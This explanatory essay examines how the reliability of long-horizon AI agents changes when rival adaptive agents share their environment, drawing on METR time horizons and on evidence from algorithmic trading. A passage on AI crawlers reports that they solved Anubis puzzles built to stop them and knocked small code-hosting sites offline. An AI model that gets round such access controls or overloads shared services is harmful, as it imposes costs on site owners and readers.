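# How reliable long-horizon AI agents are when other adaptive agents share their environment

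## Task reliability, shared environments and why trading is used as evidence

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many dependent steps, over hours, days or simulated months. It is usually a language model with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and returns the results, so that the agent can run a program, read the error message and try again. A typical job is to fix a bug in a large codebase, but the same design can also run a shop, negotiate a contract or manage a portfolio. An agent's reliability is the probability that it completes its task as intended under stated conditions, including which other agents are present. An agent that reaches its target by breaking a rule its owner cares about has not completed the task as intended.

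Most measurements of reliability come from agents that work alone. But a shop has competitors, and a portfolio manager trades with people and programs that are also trying to make money. Algorithmic trading has the longest record of automated agents adapting to one another, so it serves as evidence of how reliable AI agents might be when they share an environment.

### How METR measures reliability on long tasks

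The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Researchers and businesspeople repost METR's chart of these horizons so often that many call it "the METR graph", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks, from choices that take a person a few seconds to software projects of many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, and the geometric mean of the successful human times became the length of the task. The researchers then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to the results:

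P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half.

In 2025 the best model in the study, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the frontier horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now doubles faster, about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

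A 27-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent runs unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Individual horizon estimates are also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, only 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those.

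The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

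Horizons measured on software tasks do not transfer well to other work. In a note on the method's limits, a lead researcher at METR put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter. Even within software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, so the "skilled human" in the definition is someone new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted the benchmark figures from another index, but a large gap would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal.

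A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and according to the METR note, some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or better. Nobody has measured horizons at 99%, although an owner who cannot tolerate a failure needs reliability in that range. Measuring them would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, almost none of them faulty, by the note's estimate.

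### What the task suites leave out

Kwa and colleagues listed the ways their tasks differed from real work. No task involved interacting with other autonomous agents, most environments changed only when the agent acted on them, and very few tasks penalized a single mistake. The researchers expected that coordinating or competing with others would make tasks harder, and gave the example of chess, where one blunder can greatly reduce the chance of winning. Five tasks came closest to including a rival, because they required code that could withstand an adversary.

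They did check whether messy conditions slow progress, by scoring the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes or resources are limited. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved over time at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. That is a fair reason to expect the trend to hold in somewhat messier settings. We can infer little from it about the effect of rivals, because practically none of the tasks included them, which leaves nothing to compare.

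METR has since expanded its task suite. The 73 tasks it added in January 2026 all came from HCAST, the collection of software tasks that supplied most of the longer ones in the original paper, so that update changed only the number and length of the tasks. The November update included far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary's two examples are designing AI evaluations for METR staff to score and grading philosophical arguments, and a single agent can do either without an opponent. It mentions no task with a rival, which is weak evidence that there is none, so the 27-hour figure is safest read as a measure of solo work.

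METR's testing procedure assumes that the agent works alone. METR runs each task six times independently and averages the results, which makes sense if every run has the same probability of success. If the environment contained opponents with memory, the opponents in the second run would already have seen the first, and the six results would no longer estimate a single probability. A few newer benchmarks put rival agents into a shared simulated market, but the headline time horizons do not come from them.

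### Why long tasks magnify small disturbances

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole task, then the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, but only 13% of the time if each has a 98% chance. A difference of one percentage point per step, which a short test would hardly detect, removes almost two-thirds of the successes.

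For small error rates, pⁿ is close to e^(−n(1 − p)), where n(1 − p) is the expected number of errors in the whole task, which is one in the first case and two in the second. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, while one that is 98% reliable has an even chance at 34 steps. Doubling the error rate therefore halves the horizon, which cancels about 3.6 months of progress on METR's current trend.

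Real agents depart from this simple model because they repair many of their own mistakes, and they have become better at it. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that 12 of 31 failures by an early version of GPT-4 came from repeating the same unsuccessful action, compared with only 2 of 32 by the later model o1. The p in the formula therefore has to stand for the chance that a step ends up right after any repair. Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its own time horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under the simple model, it would have had about the same chance of success on all of them.

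If errors occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of four to six, which fits a mixture of easy and hard tasks better than uniform compounding. That ratio is uncertain, since METR (2026) calculated in March that reasonable alternative curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The formula is good for showing how sensitive long tasks are to a change in p, but poor for forecasting a particular agent's success rate.

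To repair a mistake, an agent also needs time to notice it and an environment that doesn't change in the meantime. METR's tasks mostly provide both, but a rival can take both away. For example, by the time a trader spots a mistaken order, someone else may have traded against it.

### When success depends on other agents

An adaptive agent changes its behaviour in response to results, through memory, retraining or replacement by its owner. A step in a task is contested if its success depends on doing better than, or differently from, other agents. Winning an auction and selling a share before its price falls are contested steps, but compiling a program is not.

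A few contested steps can greatly reduce a task's chance of success. If 95 steps in the earlier 100-step task still succeed 99% of the time, but the other five are contested and succeed 80% of the time, overall success is 13%. That is about the same as if the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2% on all 100 steps.

The probability of success at each step then becomes a function p(N, s, v) rather than a constant, where N is the number of other agents, s is what they do and v is how fast they adapt. Each variable can matter on its own. If an agent bids for a contract against N equally good agents, it wins with probability 1/(N + 1), however capable they all are. With N held fixed, an agent that sells when everyone else is buying gets a better price than one that sells along with the crowd. A good strategy stays usable for weeks against a rival that revises its own once a month, but not against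 one that revises every second. Other agents can also raise the probability of success, since a second agent may catch the first one's error and a buyer does better with ten sellers than with one.

Agents adapt on several timescales, and each calls for a different test. Within a task, others respond while the agent is still working. If their responses push p down evenly from 99% on the first step to 97% on the last, success over 100 steps is again about 13%, even though the agent seemed reliable at the start. Only a run with live opponents would reveal this. Between deployments, owners read the results and edit instructions, memory or strategy, so an agent that passed its test in March meets different opponents in April. To detect the effect of these changes, a tester has to repeat the runs and let every participant keep what it has learned. Between model generations, owners replace the model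 itself. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a rival whose owner upgrades after seven months may have a horizon nearly four times as long, and earlier results against it are out of date.

Co-adaptation occurs when several agents each adjust to the others' adjustments. The environment can then keep changing even if nothing outside the group of agents does. A test against opponents with fixed behaviour does not measure co-adaptation.

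### The market terms needed

Most modern exchanges match trades through an order book, a list of the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $10.01 and 500 at $10.05. An agent that wants 400 shares takes the first two lots and 100 shares from the third. It pays $4,007, and the cheapest remaining offer rises to $10.05. A price change caused by a trade itself is called price impact. The purchase is a contested step, because if another buyer had taken the first 300 shares a moment earlier, the same order would have cost $4,020, or $13 more.

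Liquidity is the ease of trading a given quantity without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and to sell and earn the difference between their two prices. A market maker that expects to lose money may widen the gap between its prices or cancel its offers, so an agent that counted on liquidity when planning can find it gone when it trades. Many market makers practise high-frequency trading, in which programs place and cancel orders within thousandths or millionths of a second.

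Leverage means borrowing money to hold a larger position. If a trader buys $100 of assets with $10 of its own money and $90 of loans, a 5% fall in price wipes out half of its own money. Lenders may then demand repayment, which forces the trader to sell. The sale pushes the price down further, causing losses for everyone else who holds the same assets. Agents that have never communicated can therefore push one another into losses, sometimes within minutes, as in a flash crash.

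### How far trading can stand in for other agent work

Trading offers decades of detailed records, while long-horizon AI agents have existed for only a few years. Performance is measured in money, so a strategy that stops working shows up as a falling return, without a grader. Many of the rivals have long been automated. They also adapt at all the speeds described above. Programs revise their quotes during the day, and firms adjust their strategies between trading days and replace whole systems over the years. No benchmark for AI agents yet covers all of that.

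Applying lessons from trading to AI agents in general is still an inference. Few authors who write about markets make claims about such agents, and trading is unusual because much of it is close to zero-sum, since one trader's gain over the market average is another's shortfall. By contrast, two agents repairing different programs can both succeed. A forecast of agent performance based on trading alone would therefore tend to overstate how much rivals hurt performance.

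Markets also connect their participants more closely than most workplaces do, because everyone's trades affect a price that everyone watches. A large sale affects thousands of strangers at once. Coding agents affect each other mainly where they share a repository, a queue or computing power, so problems should spread more slowly among them. But prices also give traders quick feedback, while other work often provides none. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled in environments without clear feedback loops. An agent falling behind a competitor in such an environment may take much longer than a trader to notice.

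Few settings depend on speed as much as trading, where a microsecond can decide who gets a trade. In slower contests, such as bidding for a construction contract, an agent has time to check its work, and a person monitoring it has time to step in.

Much agent work is cooperative or involves no rival, and for that work the solo figures may be roughly right, or even too low if other agents help. The trading record is most relevant to tasks with many contested steps, such as pricing, bidding, negotiation and computer security. An agent that guards a network, for example, faces attackers who keep changing their methods, much as a trader faces competitors who adapt. The record is less relevant to tasks such as converting a company's old spreadsheets, where no one is working against the agent.

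## The arms-race view, in which rivals cancel each other's gains

On the arms-race view, an agent that gets better at a contested step benefits only until its rivals get better too. After that, everyone spends resources on the improvement and nobody wins more often than before. The best-documented case is the competition for speed among high-frequency traders, which Budish, Cramton and Shim modelled and measured in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015).

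### How a price move in one market starts a race in another

Their main example involves a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. Both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so their prices should move together. When the futures price jumps, market makers' posted offers for the fund are out of date, or stale, for a fraction of a second. Anyone who buys at the stale price can resell at a profit almost immediately. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

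Suppose five equally fast firms watch both markets, and one of them, acting as a market maker, has offered 100 shares at $10.00. News arrives that makes the shares worth $10.05. All five firms see it at the same instant. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while the other four send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, and chance decides which comes first. The market maker therefore loses $5 four times out of five. With N equally fast firms, it loses with probability (N − 1)/N.

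The market maker knows everything its rivals know and reacts just as quickly, but it still expects to lose $4 in each race. To recover the money, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices. Each of the other firms has a one-in-five chance of winning $5, which is worth $1 on average, so a firm will act as market maker only if that also earns it $1. The wider gap therefore has to bring in $5 per race, $4 to cover the loss and $1 to match what the other firms expect to make, and ordinary investors pay that $5.

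If one sniper buys equipment that makes it slightly faster than the others, it wins every race and earns $5 instead of $1, while the others earn nothing. The others then have to buy the same equipment or drop out. Once they have all bought it, each again has a one-in-five chance of winning but has paid for the equipment. In the model, firms keep entering the race until spending on speed has used up the whole prize.

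Budish and colleagues checked this against exchange data from 2005 to 2011. As traders got faster, the median duration of an opportunity between the two S&P 500 products fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The median profit per opportunity hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility. In ordinary competition, rivals would have offered better prices until the profit shrank. A race for speed doesn't shrink the profit, because the fastest trader takes all of it.

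### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Budish and colleagues valued the S&P 500 trade at about $75 million a year, but it is only one of many such trades. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, set out to measure races across a whole exchange. The usual order-book records omit attempts to buy or cancel that arrive too late, so researchers can see the winner of a race but not the losers. Britain's financial regulator obtained the full message traffic from the London Stock Exchange, including the replies sent to traders who were too late. The data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages.

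To count as a race, an event had to involve at least two participants acting on the same share at the same price, with at least one trying to trade. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. Their messages also had to arrive so close together that the second could not be a response to the first. The allowed gap was the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), plus the fastest reaction time the researchers observed, 29 microseconds. They capped it at 500 microseconds.

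The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for 22% of trading by value.

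Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both wins and losses. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. This is roughly what the model predicts for firms of nearly equal speed, while firms that are a little slower hardly ever win. The six leaders did 80% of the trading against stale offers but had posted only 42% of those offers, so much of the money came from slower participants. The leaders' investments in speed largely offset one another, but a firm that stopped investing would have joined the slower group and started losing money to the faster firms.

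The average race was worth only about £2, and a fifth of races lost money for the winner. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that latency arbitrage costs other traders about half a basis point, or £50 on a £1 million trade, and that eliminating it would cut the cost of liquidity by 17%. They put the total value of the races at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how long a race may last. The worldwide figure extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

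These figures measure the prize but not what firms spent to win it. The claim that this spending uses up the entire prize comes from the model and may be too strong. Aquilina and colleagues say the race generates billions of dollars in profits for a few trading firms and others involved in it, which suggests that some of the prize is left after the spending.

### Frequent batch auctions and the objections to them

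Budish and colleagues blame the race on the exchange's rules and propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second without showing them to anyone. It would then match them all at once, at the single price where supply meets demand.

In the example above, the market maker would have until the end of the interval to withdraw its $10.00 offer. If it failed to do so, the four snipers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up to about $10.05 and leave nothing to snipe. Being 10 microseconds faster would matter only for news that arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, or one ten-thousandth of the time, so firms would have little reason to pay for the extra speed.

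In *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) show that the argument weakens when some traders have private information. A buy order is then a sign that the share is worth more than people thought, and in a sealed auction the seller can't see how many buy orders are coming. Suppose one or two will arrive, with equal probability, and the share is worth $1 if one arrives and $2 if two do. A seller with two shares would break even by asking $1 for the first and $2 for the second, but does better by asking $1.50 for the first. If one order arrives, the seller makes 50 cents, and if two arrive, both shares still sell for $2. In their model, this extra margin remains even under perfect competition, and it can cost investors more than sniping does when trading is brisk and informed traders are common. The paper proposes fixing this by letting traders make their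 orders depend on how far demand exceeds supply in the auction.

Other economists whose work Eibelshäuser and Smetak survey worry that traders cannot be sure of a trade until the auction ends. Fricke and Gerig accounted for this risk and estimated the best interval at about half a second, while Du and Zhu used a different model and estimated a couple of auctions per second. Both results still favour batching, though at longer intervals than a tenth of a second. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) raises a more awkward problem, which is that an auction that cannot fill every order at the clearing price needs a rule for sharing out the trades. If it shares them in proportion to order size, a trader who wants 100 shares has a reason to ask for 200, and traders could end up competing by exaggerating their orders instead of by being fast.

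The best real-world test comes from Taiwan, whose stock exchange ran auctions about every five seconds until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. If the arms-race account is right, trading should have become more expensive. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared Taiwan's 100 largest stocks with Korean ones and found that trading costs did rise. Market makers lost more to faster or better-informed traders, and their other costs and profits fell too little to offset this. The rise in trading costs came from the frequently traded stocks, where races should be most common. In the less traded ones, the two effects cancelled out. Measures of price accuracy gave mixed results.

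Citadel Securities studied the same switch and reached the opposite conclusion. It found that the number of shares on offer near the current price more than doubled, while volatility fell by about 18% relative to Hong Kong. Citadel Securities is a market maker, so it has a stake in the answer. Its volatility figure is also weaker than it looks, because volatility in Taiwan fell by only about 5.5% and the rest of the 18% comes from a rise in Hong Kong. The evidence on shares offered is stronger, since Hong Kong saw no similar increase. An investor with a very large order may have gained from the switch even if smaller trades became more expensive.

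The pandemic began in the same weeks, which makes both studies harder to interpret. Taiwan's auctions also lasted 50 times as long as the tenth of a second that Budish and colleagues suggest. Indriawan and colleagues have the better evidence on trading costs because they estimated the costs of actual trades, whereas Citadel Securities used two-minute volatility as a stand-in for the gap between buying and selling prices.

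Few exchanges have adopted batch auctions as a remedy. Periodic auctions handled about 1.5% of European trading volume in January 2019, according to figures cited by Eibelshäuser and Smetak. Jagannathan (2019), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, ran three months of orders for a large Indian stock through simulated one-second auctions and got nearly the same trades and prices as in continuous trading. That suggests most investors would hardly notice the change, although he assumed that traders would keep sending the same orders. Exchanges could end the race, but they profit from it. They sell fast data feeds and space next to their computers, and they earn fees on trading volume, which rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading.

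### What a contested step does to a long task

The same logic can be applied to AI agents, although this is an extension that Budish and colleagues do not make. Take a task with 50 uncontested steps, each of which succeeds 99.5% of the time, and one contested step against an equally good rival. The agent might spend days researching and drafting a bid for a contract, for example, and then have to beat one other bidder. Its chance of success is

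0.995⁵⁰ × 0.5 ≈ 0.78 × 0.5 ≈ 39%

If a better model raises the success rate on each uncontested step to 99.9%, the agent completes all 50 of those steps 95% of the time instead of 78%, and the whole task about 48% of the time. In the simple model of independent steps, halving the error rate doubles the time horizon, so this fivefold cut in errors equals about 2.3 doublings. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported, that is a little over eight months of progress. Another fivefold cut would raise the success rate on the whole task by less than two percentage points, to 49.5%, and that rate cannot exceed 50% as long as the rival matches each improvement.

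The limit comes from the contested step, where only relative ability matters. If a is the agent's ability and r is the rival's, the chance of winning can be written simply as σ(a − r), where σ is the logistic function also used in METR's horizon curve. When both abilities rise by the same amount, the chance of winning stays the same.

An improvement that the rival has not yet matched is worth much more. An agent that wins the contested step 70% of the time completes the original task 54% of the time, up from 39%, without getting any better at the other 50 steps. Its owner has good reason to pay for that improvement. The rival's owner has an even stronger reason to catch up, because the rival's chance of winning the contested step has dropped from 50% to 30%. Once the rival catches up, both agents complete the task 39% of the time again.

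The race can also make the uncontested steps less reliable. Suppose bids are judged partly on how early they arrive, and both owners tell their agents to save time by skipping some checks. If the success rate on each uncontested step drops from 99.5% to 99%, each agent still wins half the contests but completes the task only about 30% of the time. Neither owner can restore the checks without submitting later than the other. A client that opened all bids at a fixed deadline would remove the pressure to submit early, much as a batch auction does for traders.

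### AI crawlers against the websites they load

A race of this kind has started between websites and AI crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, often to collect training data for language models. Site owners have long posted files listing pages that crawlers should not visit, but crawlers can ignore them. In January 2025 the software developer Xe Iaso released Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before it can load a page. The puzzle takes little computation for one reader, but the total adds up for a crawler downloading millions of pages. Many small sites that host open-source code installed Anubis. In August 2025 Codeberg, a nonprofit code host, reported that AI crawlers were now solving the puzzles and slowing its service again.

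Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give crawlers as an example of AI systems that already degrade shared resources. Crawlers competing for training data accidentally knocked some small code-hosting sites offline with traffic that resembled a deliberate attack.

Crawlers compete with one another as well as with the sites. If one slows down to reduce the load on an overloaded server, the others can use the capacity it frees, so the site may still go offline. Willis and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI assistants that share a service with limited capacity. If too many of them use it heavily, it slows down for everyone. As in the trading race, the competition also harms outsiders. Readers wait for puzzles to finish, and volunteers who run small sites spend their time fending off traffic.

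The comparison with trading is imperfect because copying a page leaves it in place, while taking a stale offer removes it. The evidence on crawlers is also much thinner than the London data. It consists of incidents and reports from site owners, not success rates measured over time, so it shows that each side responds to the other but not that their gains cancel out.

Even so, the crawler race shows how a step can become contested after an agent's designers have stopped thinking about it. Opening a web page used to be one of the safest steps an agent could take. Now a site that blocks automated visitors may also block a research agent requesting a single page for a harmless purpose. The agent's success rate then drops because of what other programs did.

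### What the view predicts about reliability

If the arms-race view is right, scores on solo tests should keep rising while success at contested steps stays roughly flat among agents that improve at the same pace. The gap between test results and results in use would widen with each generation of models, especially in work with many contested steps. An agent that its owner leaves unchanged should get worse in use, even though its score on a solo test would stay the same. Both patterns have counterparts elsewhere. Some economists give a similar "Red Queen" explanation for the decay of trading returns, and attackers and their targets in computer security can both improve for generations.

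The view also implies that owners will keep paying for upgrades that leave them no better off as a group. Each owner still has a reason to upgrade, because the London data show that those who fall behind do worse. But an owner who budgets for an upgrade based on a benchmark that tests the agent alone will tend to overestimate its returns, unless rivals are slow to upgrade too.

The arms-race view is limited because it applies only to the contested part of a task. Without the contested step, the agent in the calculation above goes from 78% to 95% and keeps the whole gain, whatever its rivals do. Even on the London Stock Exchange, where firms compete over millionths of a second, 78% of FTSE 100 trading by value took place outside the races. A gain that cancels out between rivals can also still benefit someone else. Aquilina and colleagues note that the move from human to electronic trading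 made trading cheaper for investors overall, with most of the fall in costs coming before the mid-2000s. Similarly, if two agents both learn to write better bids, each may still win half the contracts, but the client gets better bids.

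## The equilibrium view, in which competition removes errors

On the equilibrium view, competition makes mistakes rarer because an agent that acts on a mistake loses to one that doesn't. The population settles into an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. If this is right, other agents can make a shared environment more predictable, and a long-horizon agent can plan around prices and responses that stay roughly the same.

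### How exploiting a mistake removes it

Suppose a share is worth $10, but careless sellers offer 100 shares at $9.50, 100 at $9.70 and 100 at $9.90. A trader who knows the value buys all three lots and makes $90. The cheapest remaining offer is now $10 or more, so the opportunity is gone. The trader could profit only by buying the underpriced shares, which corrected the price even though the trader didn't intend to. The sellers are $90 poorer, so they have a reason to learn and less money with which to repeat the error.

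A market price will be right even if most traders are incompetent, as long as someone competent has enough money to trade against them. This is the best reason to expect competition to remove errors among AI agents too, because a few capable agents could correct the errors of a large, mixed population. The same could happen outside finance, although that is an inference. For example, if a purchasing agent always accepts the first quote, sellers' agents will learn to quote high, and the losses will push its owner to fix it.

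### Why some error has to remain

If traders removed every error, prices would reflect everything anyone could find out, and nobody would have a reason to look for information. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) models this problem. Traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one, and they can pay to learn part of the risky asset's return in advance. The rest of the return is luck. Traders who pay buy when the news is good, which raises the price. The others know that a high price usually means good news, so they get some of the information for free. They can't get all of it, because the asset's supply varies randomly and a small supply also raises the price.

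As more traders pay the fee, the price reveals more and there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Both effects make paying less worthwhile. Traders keep switching until those who pay and those who don't are equally well off. At that point, the share of the knowable information that the price leaves out is

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the knowable part of the return, c is the fee, a is the traders' aversion to risk, and n is the variance of the knowable part divided by the variance of the luck. If n is 1 and a × c is 0.05, the price leaves out about 10.5% of what traders could know. Halving the fee cuts that to about 5.1%. Randomness in supply does not appear in the formula, because when supply is noisier, just enough extra traders become informed to cancel the noise.

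Without any noise, the market has no equilibrium. The price would reveal everything, so each informed trader could stop paying for information and do just as well. But if they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by buying information again. Grossman and Stiglitz call the compromise between these extremes "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". They proved their results only for traders with one particular attitude to risk and for normally distributed returns, but the argument about incentives applies much more broadly. It implies that prices will become more accurate if AI agents make research cheaper, but not that the agents that do the research will be better off than everyone else.

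Spending also uses up the gains in the arms-race model, but it buys something different. Research into a company adds information to the price that would otherwise be missing, whereas a faster cable mostly determines who profits from news that every firm is about to see anyway. Both views therefore predict that an agent's private advantage will shrink, but only the equilibrium view predicts that everyone else will benefit from the spending.

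### What low regret guarantees

Grossman and Stiglitz assume that traders already know how prices relate to returns. Real agents have to learn by trial and error, and game theory has a general result about where such learning leads. The result depends on an agent's regret, which is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action, with everyone else's moves unchanged.

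For example, suppose an agent sends one job a day to one of two servers, and a job finishes on time only if its server isn't crowded. After 100 days, 60 jobs have finished on time. If the first server was uncrowded on 70 of those days, and the second on fewer, the agent's regret is 10 jobs, or 0.1 a day. An agent has low long-run regret if its average daily regret falls towards zero.

Simple rules achieve this whatever the other agents do. One rule starts by choosing both servers equally often and gradually shifts towards the one that would have done better so far. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, it can keep expected regret below 6 over 100 rounds and below 59 over 10,000, so the bound on regret per round falls from about 6% to 0.6% of the maximum payoff. The agent has to find out what the action it didn't choose would have earned.

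If every agent keeps its long-run regret low, average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint behaviour in which no agent would expect to gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to the pattern. The result follows from the definition of regret. If an agent's regret over 10,000 rounds is 0.6% per round, then no fixed action would have earned it more than an extra 0.6% per round against the others' actual moves. When this is true of every agent, the record of their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within 0.6% per round.

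This guarantee still allows bad outcomes. In the earlier example of two bidders that skip their checks to submit sooner, both can have low regret, because either one would lose contests if it alone restored the checks. Sellers may likewise settle on prices above the competitive level. The theorem also does not determine a single outcome. If two agents share a machine that only one can use at a time, the first can take mornings and the second evenings, or the reverse, or they can alternate.

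The agents' behaviour may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, two learning agents can cycle through the three moves indefinitely, even though each plays every move a third of the time on average. A tester who watched either agent only during a long run of "rock" would predict its later play badly.

Low regret has two further limits for long-horizon agents. Regret holds the other agents' moves fixed, but adaptive rivals would have responded to a different choice. A seller considering a price cut needs to know how its competitors would respond, which it can't learn from having low regret. The guarantee also needs many rounds. A trading program may get thousands in a day, but an agent that bids for ten contracts a year will meet new rivals long before it has bid often enough for its average regret to be informative.

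### Automated quotes on the New York Stock Exchange

Some of the best evidence that automation improved a real market comes from 2003. Until then, clerks at the New York Stock Exchange entered most changes to the best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange replaced this manual process with software that updated the quotes whenever the order book changed, starting with six stocks in January and finishing in May. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) used the staggered schedule as a natural experiment, comparing stocks that had the software with stocks that did not yet have it. Quicker quotes made trading programs more useful, and electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of stocks.

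The cost of trading the largest companies' shares, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, fell by 0.17 basis points, or $17 on a $1 million trade. That cost averaged about 3.7 basis points over 2001 to 2005. Fewer shares were on offer at the best price, but the authors calculated that even large buyers came out ahead. They found no reliable effect for the smallest companies, most of which switched on the same final day, leaving little to compare.

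The saving came from market makers losing less to better-informed traders, because programs could cancel or change an offer before someone took it at a stale price. Hendershott and colleagues had said an arms race was possible, but in this case the programs that updated quotes gained more than the programs that tried to trade against stale ones. The version they published in 2011 reached the same conclusion about large stocks.

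Market makers' revenue per trade rose, which fits the equilibrium view less well. The researchers had expected competition to lower it, and they suggest that it rose because good algorithms took time to build, so the first few faced little competition from one another. The experiment mainly shows what happened when programs replaced clerks and floor traders, whereas the firms in the London races of 2015 had already automated.

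### Language-model traders and the true value of a share

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in a laboratory market where people usually produce a bubble, a rise in price far above what an asset is worth. Each agent starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, cash earns 5% interest and every share pays either 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters buy back all shares for 14 each. A share is worth 14 throughout, because its average payment of 0.7 is 5% of 14, the same return as on cash. The agents can adapt, because each writes down plans and lessons that it can read in the next round.

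When all 20 traders were copies of one model, the typical gap between the price and 14 (the square root of the study's mean squared error) was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o and 5.1 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models. For the average price in human markets, it was about 21. Prices therefore stayed much closer to 14 with every model than with people, but Henning and colleagues classed only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as rational. Three other models produced human-like price rises, and with Gemini 1.5 Pro the price fell well below 14 before it recovered.

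The researchers also ran three markets with four copies of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, while the third had a bubble, though a smaller one than people produce. The models' average final holdings ranged only from 669 to 690. Trading only moves cash and shares between agents, so an agent that never traded would have finished at the overall average of about 679. GPT-4o had priced the share well among its own copies but finished at 671, slightly behind GPT-3.5. Mistral Large came first, although it had formed a mild bubble among its own copies. Three markets are too few to rank the models, but there is no sign in these results that pricing the share accurately gave a model an advantage over its rivals.

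### Herding compared with finance professionals

A price can also be wrong because traders copy one another instead of using their own information. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, repeated an earlier experiment but replaced its 32 London finance professionals with four language models. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act one at a time, and each sees the past trades, the current price and a private signal that is right 70% of the time.

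In the first version, traders always do best by following their own signals. The models did so fully in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly to the trades, so copying the crowd is sometimes the profitable choice. The models followed their own signals 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals. The models never copied the crowd, even though doing so would have been the best choice in 37% of their decisions.

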